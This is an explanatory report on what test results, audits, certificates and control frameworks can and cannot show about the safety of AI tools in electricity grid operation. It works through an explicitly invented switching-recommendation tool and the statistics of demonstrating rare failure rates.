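# What Assurance Evidence Can Establish About the Safety of AI in Critical Energy Infrastructure

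## What would it mean for AI in an energy network to be safe?

Companies that run electricity grids, gas pipelines and power stations use artificial intelligence to predict consumption, identify equipment that needs repair, advise control-room staff and, in a few places, operate part of the system directly. Before they rely on such a tool, they and their regulators want reasons to trust it. Assurance evidence is anything offered as such a reason, such as a test result, an audit report, a certificate or a record of past operation. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) counts the lack of settled assurance methods among the barriers to wider use and warns that companies without them may move too cautiously or deploy tools without adequate safeguards.

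The value of evidence depends on the claim it has to support, and claims about energy AI are often vague. Someone who calls a tool "trustworthy" might mean that it passed an audit, that it rarely crashes, or that nobody will get hurt. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a grid works.

### How a grid stays up

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption every second. When consumption exceeds generation, the turbines that feed the grid slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls; it rises when there is too much generation. European operators hold the frequency at 50 hertz and North American operators at 60. Forecasts are never quite right and power stations change their output at short notice, so the operator has to buy control energy to make up the difference, as Steiner explains for the Swiss operator Swissgrid in *Artificial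 intelligence in grid operations*. Gas networks don't have to be balanced as tightly, because the pipes hold a reserve of compressed gas.

Besides balancing supply and demand, a network must keep the power on each line below the level at which the line overheats and sags. Nobody can direct power down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of the network. To relieve an overloaded line, staff can pay power stations to change their output. They can also open or close circuit breakers, which changes how the network is connected and costs very little.

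Operators run the grid from a control room, where software estimates the state of the whole grid from substation measurements that arrive every few seconds. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the operator's tasks as forecasting, scheduling and dispatching generation, evaluating the state of the grid, and restoring service quickly after a fault. *Volta programme* (Ahmadi) describes Britain's national control centre as the hub for both generation decisions and contingency planning. The job is getting busier. According to the UK government, the number of balancing instructions at the centre rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

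Some events happen too fast for people to respond. If a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, typically within a fraction of a second. The relay does this by measuring current and voltage at the end of the line. Relays protect equipment and the people near it, but they do not guarantee supply. The power the line was carrying moves at once to other lines, and if one of those overloads, its relay may disconnect it as well. A chain of such disconnections can turn a local fault into a blackout.

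The standard defence is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep operating within its limits after losing any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Control-room software repeatedly checks this by removing components one at a time from a model of the grid.

A small invented network shows how the rule affects switching. A power station at A feeds two towns, B with a load of 90 megawatts and C with 210. Three lines join A to B, B to C and A to C. All three resist the flow of power equally, so two thirds of each town's supply takes the direct line and one third goes through the other town. The line from A to B therefore carries two thirds of 90 plus one third of 210, which is 130 megawatts and exceeds its limit of 120. The other two lines each have a limit of 320. Opening the line between B and C removes the overload immediately. The flow from A to B drops to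 90 megawatts, and the flow from A to C rises from 170 to 210, well within that line's limit.

But the action that fixes the problem on the screen also removes B's second route, and this loss stays hidden until the next fault. Before the switch, the town would still have had a supply through C after a fault on A–B. Now the same fault would cut off its power. The network already could not withstand the loss of A–C, and now it cannot withstand the loss of A–B either.

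### From forecasts to automatic control

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts grid AI by task: detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business uses. Sorting it by how directly a wrong output can cause a physical effect is more useful for assessing safety.

AI forecasts affect the grid only when people or market software act on them. ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of the load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast the charge held in the system's batteries and the consumption of large flexible users. The tools update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). A bad forecast can leave the grid short of reserve, but operators hold reserves because forecasts go wrong. The same paper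 lists decision support for operators only as a potential use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, had already discussed AI in real-time operations in a white paper of November 2024. Both documents are now mainly a record of early thinking in the American industry.

Maintenance tools cause harm mostly by missing faults that then go unrepaired. Entergy Louisiana, a US utility, uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues cite a figure of 536 prevented outages, which must be an estimate because prevented outages can't be counted directly. The gas industry has similar tools, and the UK government lists predictive maintenance among the current uses of AI in oil and gas abroad. A model that wrongly rates a pipeline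 compressor as healthy may lead its owner to put off an inspection, with any resulting harm coming weeks later. A maintenance tool can also go beyond informing crews and act on the grid itself. Stewart and colleagues describe the Entergy system as rerouting power automatically, and to the extent that it does, a wrong prediction can cause harm much more directly.

AI that advises operators is closer to the physical grid, with one human decision in between. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, recommends switching actions to relieve congestion. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the first decision-support tool of its kind in real control rooms, where staff use it to plan for the following day. *GridOptions tool*, TenneT's paper on the first version, says the approach is attractive because switching is cheap and the software can search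 more of the possible network configurations than people have time to. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that such tools still only assist, passing context and recommendations one way to the operator.

In automatic control, nobody approves the AI's decisions before they take effect. Swissgrid's Optimizer selects and activates offers of control energy by itself, while operators keep an overview and check the results regularly. According to Steiner, who writes for the company, the Optimizer began as an advisory tool that control-room staff hardly used, partly because using it took so long. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot, which went into live operation between January and May 2025. A tool may therefore gain autonomy because its advice was inconvenient to use, even if that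 advice was never shown to be safe. Steiner reports no error rate for either version.

Swissgrid is a narrow exception, since the Optimizer buys energy and does not reconfigure the network. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (June 2026), Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, described the autonomous operation of grid functions as neither mature nor commonplace anywhere. PJM, a large US grid operator, takes the same position on its own operations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) asks for better tools and rules out talk of autonomous operation.

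### Conformity, safety, reliability and legal compliance

People often treat four claims about such tools as if they were one.

Conformity means meeting the requirements written in a framework or standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Safety means keeping the risk of harm to people, equipment and the environment acceptably low in a stated use. For a component, reliability means doing its job for a stated time under stated conditions, while for a grid it means keeping supply adequate and withstanding disturbances. Legal compliance means meeting the duties that law, licences and mandatory standards place on a particular company.

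Each can hold while another fails. For example, a company might have everything a control framework requires, including a risk policy, a named owner for the tool, a log of tests and a yearly review. If somebody then entered the wrong rating for one transformer in the network model, the tool could recommend actions that overload the transformer. The company would still conform to the framework, because it had followed the required process.

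A tool that never recommends anything cannot give a harmful recommendation, so by that measure it is perfectly safe, but it is also useless. Even its safety depends on the company using it. If the company has stopped training staff to find switching actions themselves, getting no recommendation during an overload is dangerous too.

The reliability of an AI tool is also different from the reliability of the grid. A tool may crash every week without affecting the grid's reliability, because operators go back to their old methods for an hour. Another tool may always answer within 30 seconds, as its specification requires, and still make the grid less reliable because the specification omits voltage.

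An AI tool's quality and its legal compliance can diverge in either direction. Stewart and colleagues observe that no widespread regulation covers the use of AI in the electric sector, so a company can deploy a poor advisory tool without breaking any rule about AI. ERCOT points out that NERC's security standards for critical infrastructure may need new definitions before they properly accommodate cloud computing. A company could therefore breach those standards by running a tool on the wrong kind of server, even if all the tool's recommendations were sound.

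Careful sources also blur these distinctions. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, an Idaho National Laboratory (INL) reference page on switching software, lists the limits that a recommended action must respect, including N-1 and protection limits. Under the heading of environment and safety, it also states that the technology "poses no safety risks". This seems to refer to construction, since software needs no new towers or corridors. The statement is false if it is taken to cover the consequences of a wrong recommendation.

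### An invented example: the switching tool

Consider an invented transmission company that buys an AI tool for its control room to recommend switching actions that relieve overloaded lines. *Power Grid Topology Control* traces the idea of such switching to 1980 and describes a 2016 study of the PJM network in which optimised switching did better than solutions drawn from operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. INL describes an existing software product that reads the estimated state of the grid, evaluates feasible switching actions and offers operators a choice of actions, with the sequence of steps for each. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, reports that TenneT uses machine learning for this purpose alongside other measures against congestion. The supplier in this example and all the figures that follow are also invented.

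The tool takes in breaker positions, measured flows and voltages, forecasts of load and wind for the next few hours, the list of equipment out for maintenance, and the company's model of its network, with the rating of every line. It outputs a ranked list of up to three switching actions, each with the flows it predicts, or a message that it has found none. The supplier trained the tool's AI model on simulated grids, sells it to several companies and sends out updates. The operators on shift use the tool and decide whether to act. The supplier is already advertising a later version that could operate the breakers itself.

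A wrong recommendation could relieve one line but overload another, whose relay would then disconnect it and start a chain of trips. It could leave a town with only one supply route, as in the three-line network above. It could also put voltage on a line where a crew is working, which would be the worst outcome for the individuals concerned.

An operator has to approve each action the tool proposes. A conventional power-flow program then recalculates the result and blocks any action that breaks a fixed limit or the N-1 rule. Locks and permits keep equipment under maintenance disconnected, and protective relays act if all else fails. The recalculation and the relays are independent safeguards because they work without the AI. However, the recalculation is not fully independent, because the power-flow program uses the same measurements and network model as the tool, so a wrong line rating would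 cause errors in both.

The safety claim for the advisory version is that, within its operating conditions, the tool gives a harmful recommendation on no more than one demand in 10,000.

Each term needs fixing. A demand is an occasion on which a line is over its limit, or would be after the loss of one component, and the control room asks the tool for an action. A recommendation is harmful if carrying it out, in the true state of the grid at that moment, would do any of the following:

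- push a component or a voltage beyond its limit;
- leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of a component whose loss it could have withstood before;
- put voltage on equipment where people are working.

The definition counts a harmful recommendation even if an operator or the power-flow program catches it. Otherwise the figure would measure the whole control room, and the tool could get worse without anyone noticing. A message that no action exists is not a harmful recommendation, so a tool that gave only that message would pass. The company therefore also has to require a usable answer on some stated share of demands.

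The operating conditions are the company's own network, with load between 30% and 95% of the record peak, at most three lines out for maintenance, a valid estimate of the grid's state from the past five minutes, and the exact model version the company accepted. They exclude restoration after a blackout and the next software update.

A failure rate that is tolerable for a tool that gives advice may be far too high for one that acts by itself, even if the model is the same. At 20 demands a day, a tool that only just met the target of one harmful recommendation in 10,000 demands would give one about every 500 days, and the safeguards would have to stop it. If the later version switched breakers by itself and ran every five minutes, it would face 288 demands a day, and the same rate would mean a harmful action about every five weeks.

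The figure is also an average, so it can hide errors concentrated in certain conditions. Suppose that days with three lines out produce 1% of all demands. The tool could be wrong on one in a hundred of those demands, be right on all the others, and still meet the target exactly. The grid has the least room for error on those days, and a company that cares about them has to set a separate figure for them.

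### From evidence to claim

Suppose the supplier reports that operators at other companies have followed 3,000 recommendations without an incident. This is evidence, but it does not establish the safety claim by itself. Someone has to argue that the other grids resemble this one, that the mix of easy and hard days was similar, that the model is the same version, and that 3,000 cases can support a claim about a rate of one in 10,000.

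The argument must also justify inferring "no harmful recommendation" from "no incident". In the three-line network, opening the line between B and C was harmful by the definition above, but it would have caused an incident only if A–B had failed before someone closed B–C again. Most breaches of N-1 end without an outage. An incident-free record is therefore weak evidence of how often the tool left a grid exposed. To find out, an engineer would have to recover the state of the grid at the time of each recommendation and calculate what the loss of each component would have done.

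Engineers call this kind of structured argument, which connects evidence to a claim through premises, an assurance case. Test results, simulations, certificates and human oversight all need such premises, and even accurate evidence doesn't support a claim if the premise connecting them is false. A premise can fail simply because records are missing. The recalculation just described needs records of the tool's inputs and outputs, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why.

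## What does conformity with an AI control framework show?

When a regulator asks how an energy company controls its AI, the company can cite a control framework, which is a published set of practices or requirements for managing AI risk. The transmission company in the example might state that it manages the switching tool in line with the NIST framework, or show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. The value of either as evidence depends first on whether the framework contains requirements that an auditor can check or only advice.

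### What the frameworks ask for

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for voluntary use in any industry. The framework has four functions: Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and the people it could affect, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers decisions about the risks. Under these functions NIST lists 72 outcomes. One is that the company has shown that the system is valid and reliable, and has documented how far that result applies outside the conditions in which the developers built it. A company that took this outcome seriously would have much of the evidence it needs to support the safety claim. But NIST lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate. One company could accept one harmful recommendation in every 100 demands and another could accept only one in 10,000, and both could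 say they are aligned with the framework. NIST does not certify alignment, so the claim is usually the company's own.

A statement of alignment also needs to give the framework's version number, because NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment on 9 December 2026. The draft is called the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0 and keeps the same four functions.

NIST is also planning a profile that applies the general framework to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced it in April in *Concept Note*, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors it is meant for. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they need. Sheh and Stanley want it to address deterministic behaviour, fail-safe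 operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of all at once). One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system whose owner watches for changes that take it outside the conditions in which it was verified. The safety claim for the switching tool needs the same idea, there called operating conditions. NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, so no company can yet conform to it.

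ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which a company directs its work on AI. The company must set objectives, assess risks, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. An outside certification body can then audit the company and issue a certificate.

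The guidance that applies most directly to control rooms is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA and other security agencies, nine in all, from seven countries. It covers AI connected to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether it suits the task, to set up governance and assurance, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies ask owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies add that current international AI standards are broadly aligned to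 office-type IT systems, so a company can't assume that a general AI standard covers its control room.

Even this guidance leaves a lot of room for a weak assessment. The agencies include a fictional example for an AI tool that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and it caps the tool's use of network bandwidth at 80%. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early, and it omits the risk that the tool might miss a failure. It requires "reliable predictive failure detection" but gives no figure for reliability. An engineer could follow the example faithfully without finding out how many failures the tool misses.

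In Britain, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the second edition of the energy regulator's guidance, sets out good practice on governance, risk and competence. It supplements licence conditions and other legal duties. Ofgem mostly describes the results it wants and leaves the method to the company, because it reasons that fixed rules could not anticipate every use of a fast-changing technology. It lists the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among several approaches that it keeps under review and that companies should consider in proportion to the risk, so a company can follow the guidance without conforming to either. The guidance's link for the NIST framework leads to a draft from August 2022, which is another reason to ask which version a company means.

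Ofgem also states that AI systems cannot be fully tested and that measuring the overall uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible. It concludes that the wider system around the AI will have to provide much of the reliability. A review of the switching tool's AI model alone would therefore miss most of what keeps the grid safe, including the power-flow recalculation, the permits and the relays.

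### Certified companies and certified products

A certification body issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to an organisation after examining how the organisation manages AI, within a stated scope, and finding that its management system meets the standard. The body has not certified the switching tool. The tool may be outside the scope, because a company can certify the department that runs its customer chatbot and leave out the control room.

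Product certification, by contrast, tests the product itself. A laboratory can feed simulated fault currents into a protective relay, time the response and compare it with a limit in a product standard. The certificate names the model of relay. A similar certificate for the switching tool would need a standard that stated how often the tool may be wrong, on what kind of grid and under what conditions. The certificate would also cover only one version of the software, which the supplier updates. The international rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid a certified company to put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

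Even for the management system, an auditor can separately assess whether a control would work if people carried it out as written (its design) and whether people do carry it out every time, over months (its operation). SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing service companies, makes this distinction explicit. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

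One control may require operators to find switching actions themselves if the tool fails. The written procedure may be excellent, but nobody learns whether it works until a supervisor turns the tool off on a busy afternoon and watches the shift handle an overload. An auditor who reads the procedure and the training records has checked the control's design and some evidence that it operates. The records may not show whether half the shift has gone two years without planning a switching action unaided.

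### From "the model is tested" to a safe recommendation

One of the commonest controls is that the company tests each model before deploying it. To get from that control to the claim that the tool is safe, five statements have to be true:

1. The company has a policy that it tests every model version before deployment.
2. Staff followed the policy for the version now in use.
3. The test was suitable for the claim.
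4. The result was good enough.
5. The result still holds in operation.

An auditor can easily check that the policy exists by looking in the files. Checking that it was followed takes more work, but the auditor can pick a few versions and ask for the test report, the date and the signature for each. This check catches real failures, such as a supplier's update that went live on a Friday with a test report dated the following Tuesday.

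Judging the third statement requires knowledge of the grid. Suppose the engineers ran the tool on 2,000 overloads from the company's archive and checked each recommendation with the power-flow program. If the company has always avoided having three lines out at once, the archive has almost no such days, even though the operating conditions include them. And because the power-flow program uses the same network model as the tool, a wrong line rating in that model would lead the engineers to count a harmful recommendation as a success.

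Suppose the policy sets the pass mark at 99%, and the tool gave a harmful recommendation in 12 of the 2,000 cases, or 0.6%. The tool passed and the company followed its policy, but the rate of harmful recommendations was 60 times the rate in the safety claim. An auditor who sees "pass" in the report learns that the result met the company's own criterion, which somebody may have chosen because the previous version could meet it.

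The last statement concerns time, because a good result from March may no longer apply in October if a new wind farm has changed the power flows or the supplier has updated the model. CISA and its partners list such drift among the main risks and recommend continued validation, which is a further control with its own chain of five statements.

A typical management-system audit covers the first two statements and part of the third. Under the ISO/IEC 42001 control on verification and validation, the company has to define and document its measures and specify criteria for using them. The auditor can confirm that the company did this and kept to it. Certification auditors also assess whether the management system is effective, but largely against objectives the company set for itself. An auditor who happens to know power systems might ask why the test contained no days with three lines out, but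 the certificate doesn't show whether anyone asked.

The agencies' guidance covers the third statement in more detail than the general frameworks do. It recommends testing first on dedicated test infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware connected, and only then in production. It says owners should begin testing in production after "sufficient testing", but doesn't define "sufficient". The agencies could hardly define it for every plant, but safety then depends on each owner's judgment of how much testing is enough.

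Some invented figures show why better auditing of the early steps has limited value. Suppose a regulator gives each of the five statements a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. An audit that established the first two beyond doubt would raise it to 0.9 cubed, which is 73%. Repeating that audit every month would not raise it any further, because the remaining doubt lies in the test, the pass mark and the changes since. (The tool may still be safe when the argument fails, but then the company doesn't know that it is.)

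### Do certified companies do better?

A certificate could still be useful evidence if certified companies had better results than uncertified ones, whatever the auditors examined. Researchers have studied whether they do for older management-system standards.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. The results were weaker for injuries, the outcome closest to safety. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but total injury costs did not.

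In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved a facility's compliance with government regulations. They argue that the standard's good reputation rewards companies for costly steps they would not take alone. This is encouraging for certification, but the outcome studied was legal compliance, which ISO 14001 requires companies to commit to. The finding does not show that a standard also improves outcomes that its requirements address only indirectly, such as the rate of harmful switching recommendations.

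In both studies, companies chose whether to certify, which makes the effect of certification harder to isolate. Certification costs a well-run company less because it already keeps the records, and such a company would probably have done better than its rivals anyway. Matching companies by industry and size removes some of this difference, but researchers rarely have a measure of management quality. Certification can also increase sales without changing how anyone works, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. This could explain part of the sales growth among the ISO 9001 adopters, but it would not explain a fall in injuries. Safety outcomes are therefore more informative than sales, so it matters that the effect on injuries was small.

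Neither study was about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and serious failures of energy AI should be rare, so there would be few to count in a study of the standard's effect on safety. Suppose 100 companies held the certificate for three years, and that each would have had one serious AI incident every 50 years without it. The expected total would be six incidents if certification had no effect and three if it halved the risk. But even with no effect, there would be three or fewer incidents about 15% of the time. Researchers could get more data by counting smaller events, such as harmful recommendations that a safeguard blocked, but certified and uncertified companies would have to log these events in the same way. Certified companies probably log more of them, which might be enough to make them look worse.

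### New York's audit of utilities

A New York inquiry will test how much a regulator can learn from companies' AI controls. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission opened the inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, which Walton (2026) calls an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. According to the fuller text in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order gave the utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies, procedures and protocols. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must also state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, and report again twice a year.

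In the order, the commission described its concerns but made no findings about any particular utility. It wrote that AI systems are prone to hallucinations, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and that these could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. It cited uses such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that its uses of AI include customer service and inspections. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies.

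The commission intends to judge the utilities' procedures for "adequacy and robustness against commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The inquiry therefore mainly addresses the first of the five statements. It can establish whether a utility has a testing policy and whether that policy resembles what NIST or ISO recommends. Neither news account mentions a request for test results, pass marks or failure rates. A utility with a well-written policy and a badly chosen test could do better in such a review than a small water company with a sound test and two pages of procedure.

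The inventory may be more useful than the policies. A regulator can't ask about a tool it doesn't know exists, and reports every six months would show which tools have moved from advising staff to acting by themselves, provided that the utilities describe them accurately. New York has reason to be careful, because New York Focus found that several high-profile programs were missing from the AI inventory that state agencies compiled under a 2024 policy. The commission could check the utilities' lists against purchasing records and the software that auditors find running, and could interview control-room staff about which tools they use.

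### What a missing control reveals

A missing control can reveal a lot about safety, although having one on paper proves little. If the transmission company cannot name the person responsible for the switching tool, nobody has clear authority to turn it off when its recommendations look odd. If the company has no inventory of its AI systems, it may not know that a supplier has added an AI feature to software it already uses. If it has no fallback plan, the operators on shift will have to improvise when the tool crashes during an overload. An auditor can find all three gaps in a day without knowing how the AI model works, and the company can close them before an incident.

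A missing control is stronger evidence than a present one because the controls are common, even among unsafe companies. Suppose that 98% of companies that run their AI safely have a written fallback plan, and that 70% of the unsafe ones have it too, because a plan is easy to write. If a regulator starts with even odds that a company is safe, seeing the plan raises that chance only from 50% to 58%, while finding no plan lowers it to about 6%. These figures are invented, but the pattern will hold for any control that nearly every careful company has and many careless ones can copy.

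Conformity would be stronger evidence of safety if it required a test that a company can't pass with documents alone. Suppose the auditor asks for a live drill in which operators relieve an overload without the tool. If 98% of safe companies pass but only 20% of unsafe ones do, a pass raises the chance that a company is safe from 50% to 83%.

A control can exist without being documented, though. Ofgem accepts that small organisations may govern AI effectively through less formal arrangements. In a control room with six operators, everyone may know whom to call about the tool even though nobody has written it down. The auditor then has to ask the operators whom they would call, preferably one at a time, and check whether they all give the same name.

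Finding a gap does not close it either. In 2023 New York's state comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in New York City's agencies. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's office followed up three years later, the city had only partially carried out the recommendations. The agencies kept using AI while many of the weaknesses found in the first audit remained.

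## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Control frameworks leave each company to decide how many demands a test should include, and for rare failures that number largely determines what the test can show. If a tool gives 12 harmful recommendations in 2,000 demands, engineers can estimate its failure rate. A much better tool will probably give none in 2,000 demands, and the company then has to work out what that result shows about the tool's failure rate.

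### Tests without a failure

Suppose the tool gives a harmful recommendation with probability p on every demand, whatever happened on the demands before. Its chance of getting through n demands without one is (1 − p)^n. For example, a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 demands and a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000. The 95% upper limit is the failure probability at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

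(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The supplier in the example reported 3,000 recommendations without an incident. Even if engineers recalculated every one and found none harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful recommendations would be about one in 1,000, ten times the rate in the safety claim. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 demands without a harmful recommendation. At 20 demands a day, that takes about four years.

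A tool that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, but this doesn't mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If nearly every tool on the market missed the target, many of those that passed would still be bad. The test also rejects some good tools. A tool ten times better than the target has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful recommendation in 30,000 demands, and so failing.

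If the tool fails once, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 gives about 4.7/n. After 30,000 demands with one failure, the limit is one in 6,300, which misses the target. The company could extend the test to 47,400 demands and accept the tool if it didn't fail again, which would take more than two further years. But that would give the tool a second chance to pass, and a tool with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 demands would pass the combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company should therefore decide before the test begins how it will treat a failure.

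A supplier is more likely to repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an older result that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. In their example, an assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally likely wants to be 99% sure that some software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. This requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If the failure came on demand 100, starting again would let the supplier stop after 4,702 demands. The cautious rule suits AI because repairing a model often means retraining it, which can introduce errors on demands that the old version handled correctly.

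### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered much stricter targets, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours often quoted for civil aircraft. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only even odds of lasting another t hours. To give it even odds of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They argued that better statistics could not solve this, because the evidence is too scarce.

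Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system failing at a permitted rate of one ten-hour flight in a billion would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

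The same arithmetic applies to the later version of the switching tool. To show with 95% confidence that it would take a harmful action no more than once in ten years, the company would need 30 years of operation without one, however many demands it faced each day. (In general, the required period is three times the target interval.)

However, Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets their target, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. The advisory tool benefits from this exception because, if it takes 30 seconds to answer, one computer could run 30,000 archived demands in about ten days. The main difficulty in supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000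 demands is therefore finding 30,000 real demands and knowing the right answer to each.

One in 10,000 is still an ambitious target. In 1993, according to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a better figure than that for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software-based primary protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and only the hardwired secondary system had to achieve one in 10,000, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). The company in the example is thus setting a commercial AI product a target ten times stricter than the one for software that shuts down a reactor. The consequences of failure differ, since several safeguards stand behind the switching tool,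 but the comparison should make a buyer suspicious of a supplier who says the target was easy to meet.

### Using evidence from before the test

A company usually has some view of a system's reliability before testing, since its engineers may have reviewed the design or seen earlier versions perform well. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the test result, but the amount of testing needed can depend heavily on how the assessor expresses the earlier belief. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor states only how likely the rate is to fall in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the requirement rises to 46,861.

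Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced this cautious approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the mathematics finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula for an assessor who has confidence θ, before testing, that the failure rate is no worse than some very good figure ε. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate meets a weaker target p is at least

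θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In this worst case, the tool's failure rate is either exactly ε or just above p. A tool with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed during the test, so one just above p is the hardest to rule out.

For the switching tool, let p be one in 10,000 and ε be one in 100,000. The number of clean demands needed for 95% confidence then depends strongly on θ:

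| Confidence before testing | Demands without a failure | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 32,700 | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 57,100 | 7.8 years |

An assessor with strong earlier evidence needs less than a third of the 30,000 demands in the ordinary calculation, while a sceptic needs nearly twice the 30,000. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-driving cars. Under the ordinary method, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a car was as safe as a human driver. Under their method, it would take 69 million with a strong earlier belief and 476 million with a weak one.

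A single failure removes the advantage of the strong belief. The calculation then also needs the lowest failure rate that any such tool could achieve. If that rate is one in a million, one harmful recommendation raises the requirement for the 90% assessor from 8,300 demands to about 54,000, more than the 47,400 in the ordinary calculation. The requirement rises because, in the new worst case, a good tool would fail only once in a million demands, so a failure during the test is strong evidence that the tool is not a good one.

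Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, 90% confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The company cannot use that argument, because its safety claim covers harmful recommendations even when the power-flow program blocks them. It could use the argument to support a claim only about harmful actions that reach the grid.

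A supplier's track record provides limited evidence about rare failures. Under a standard rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, a supplier with n successes in n attempts has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. Nine successful products would give 91%. But a product counts as a success only if it fails on no more than one in 100,000 demands. Showing that for one product would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, so few suppliers will know how many of their products have succeeded.

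### Four assumptions

The 3/n rule depends on independent demands, representative test cases, known correct answers and an unchanged system. If any of these is missing, the tool's failure rate can be much higher than the upper limit the rule gives, even if the company has 30,000 clean results.

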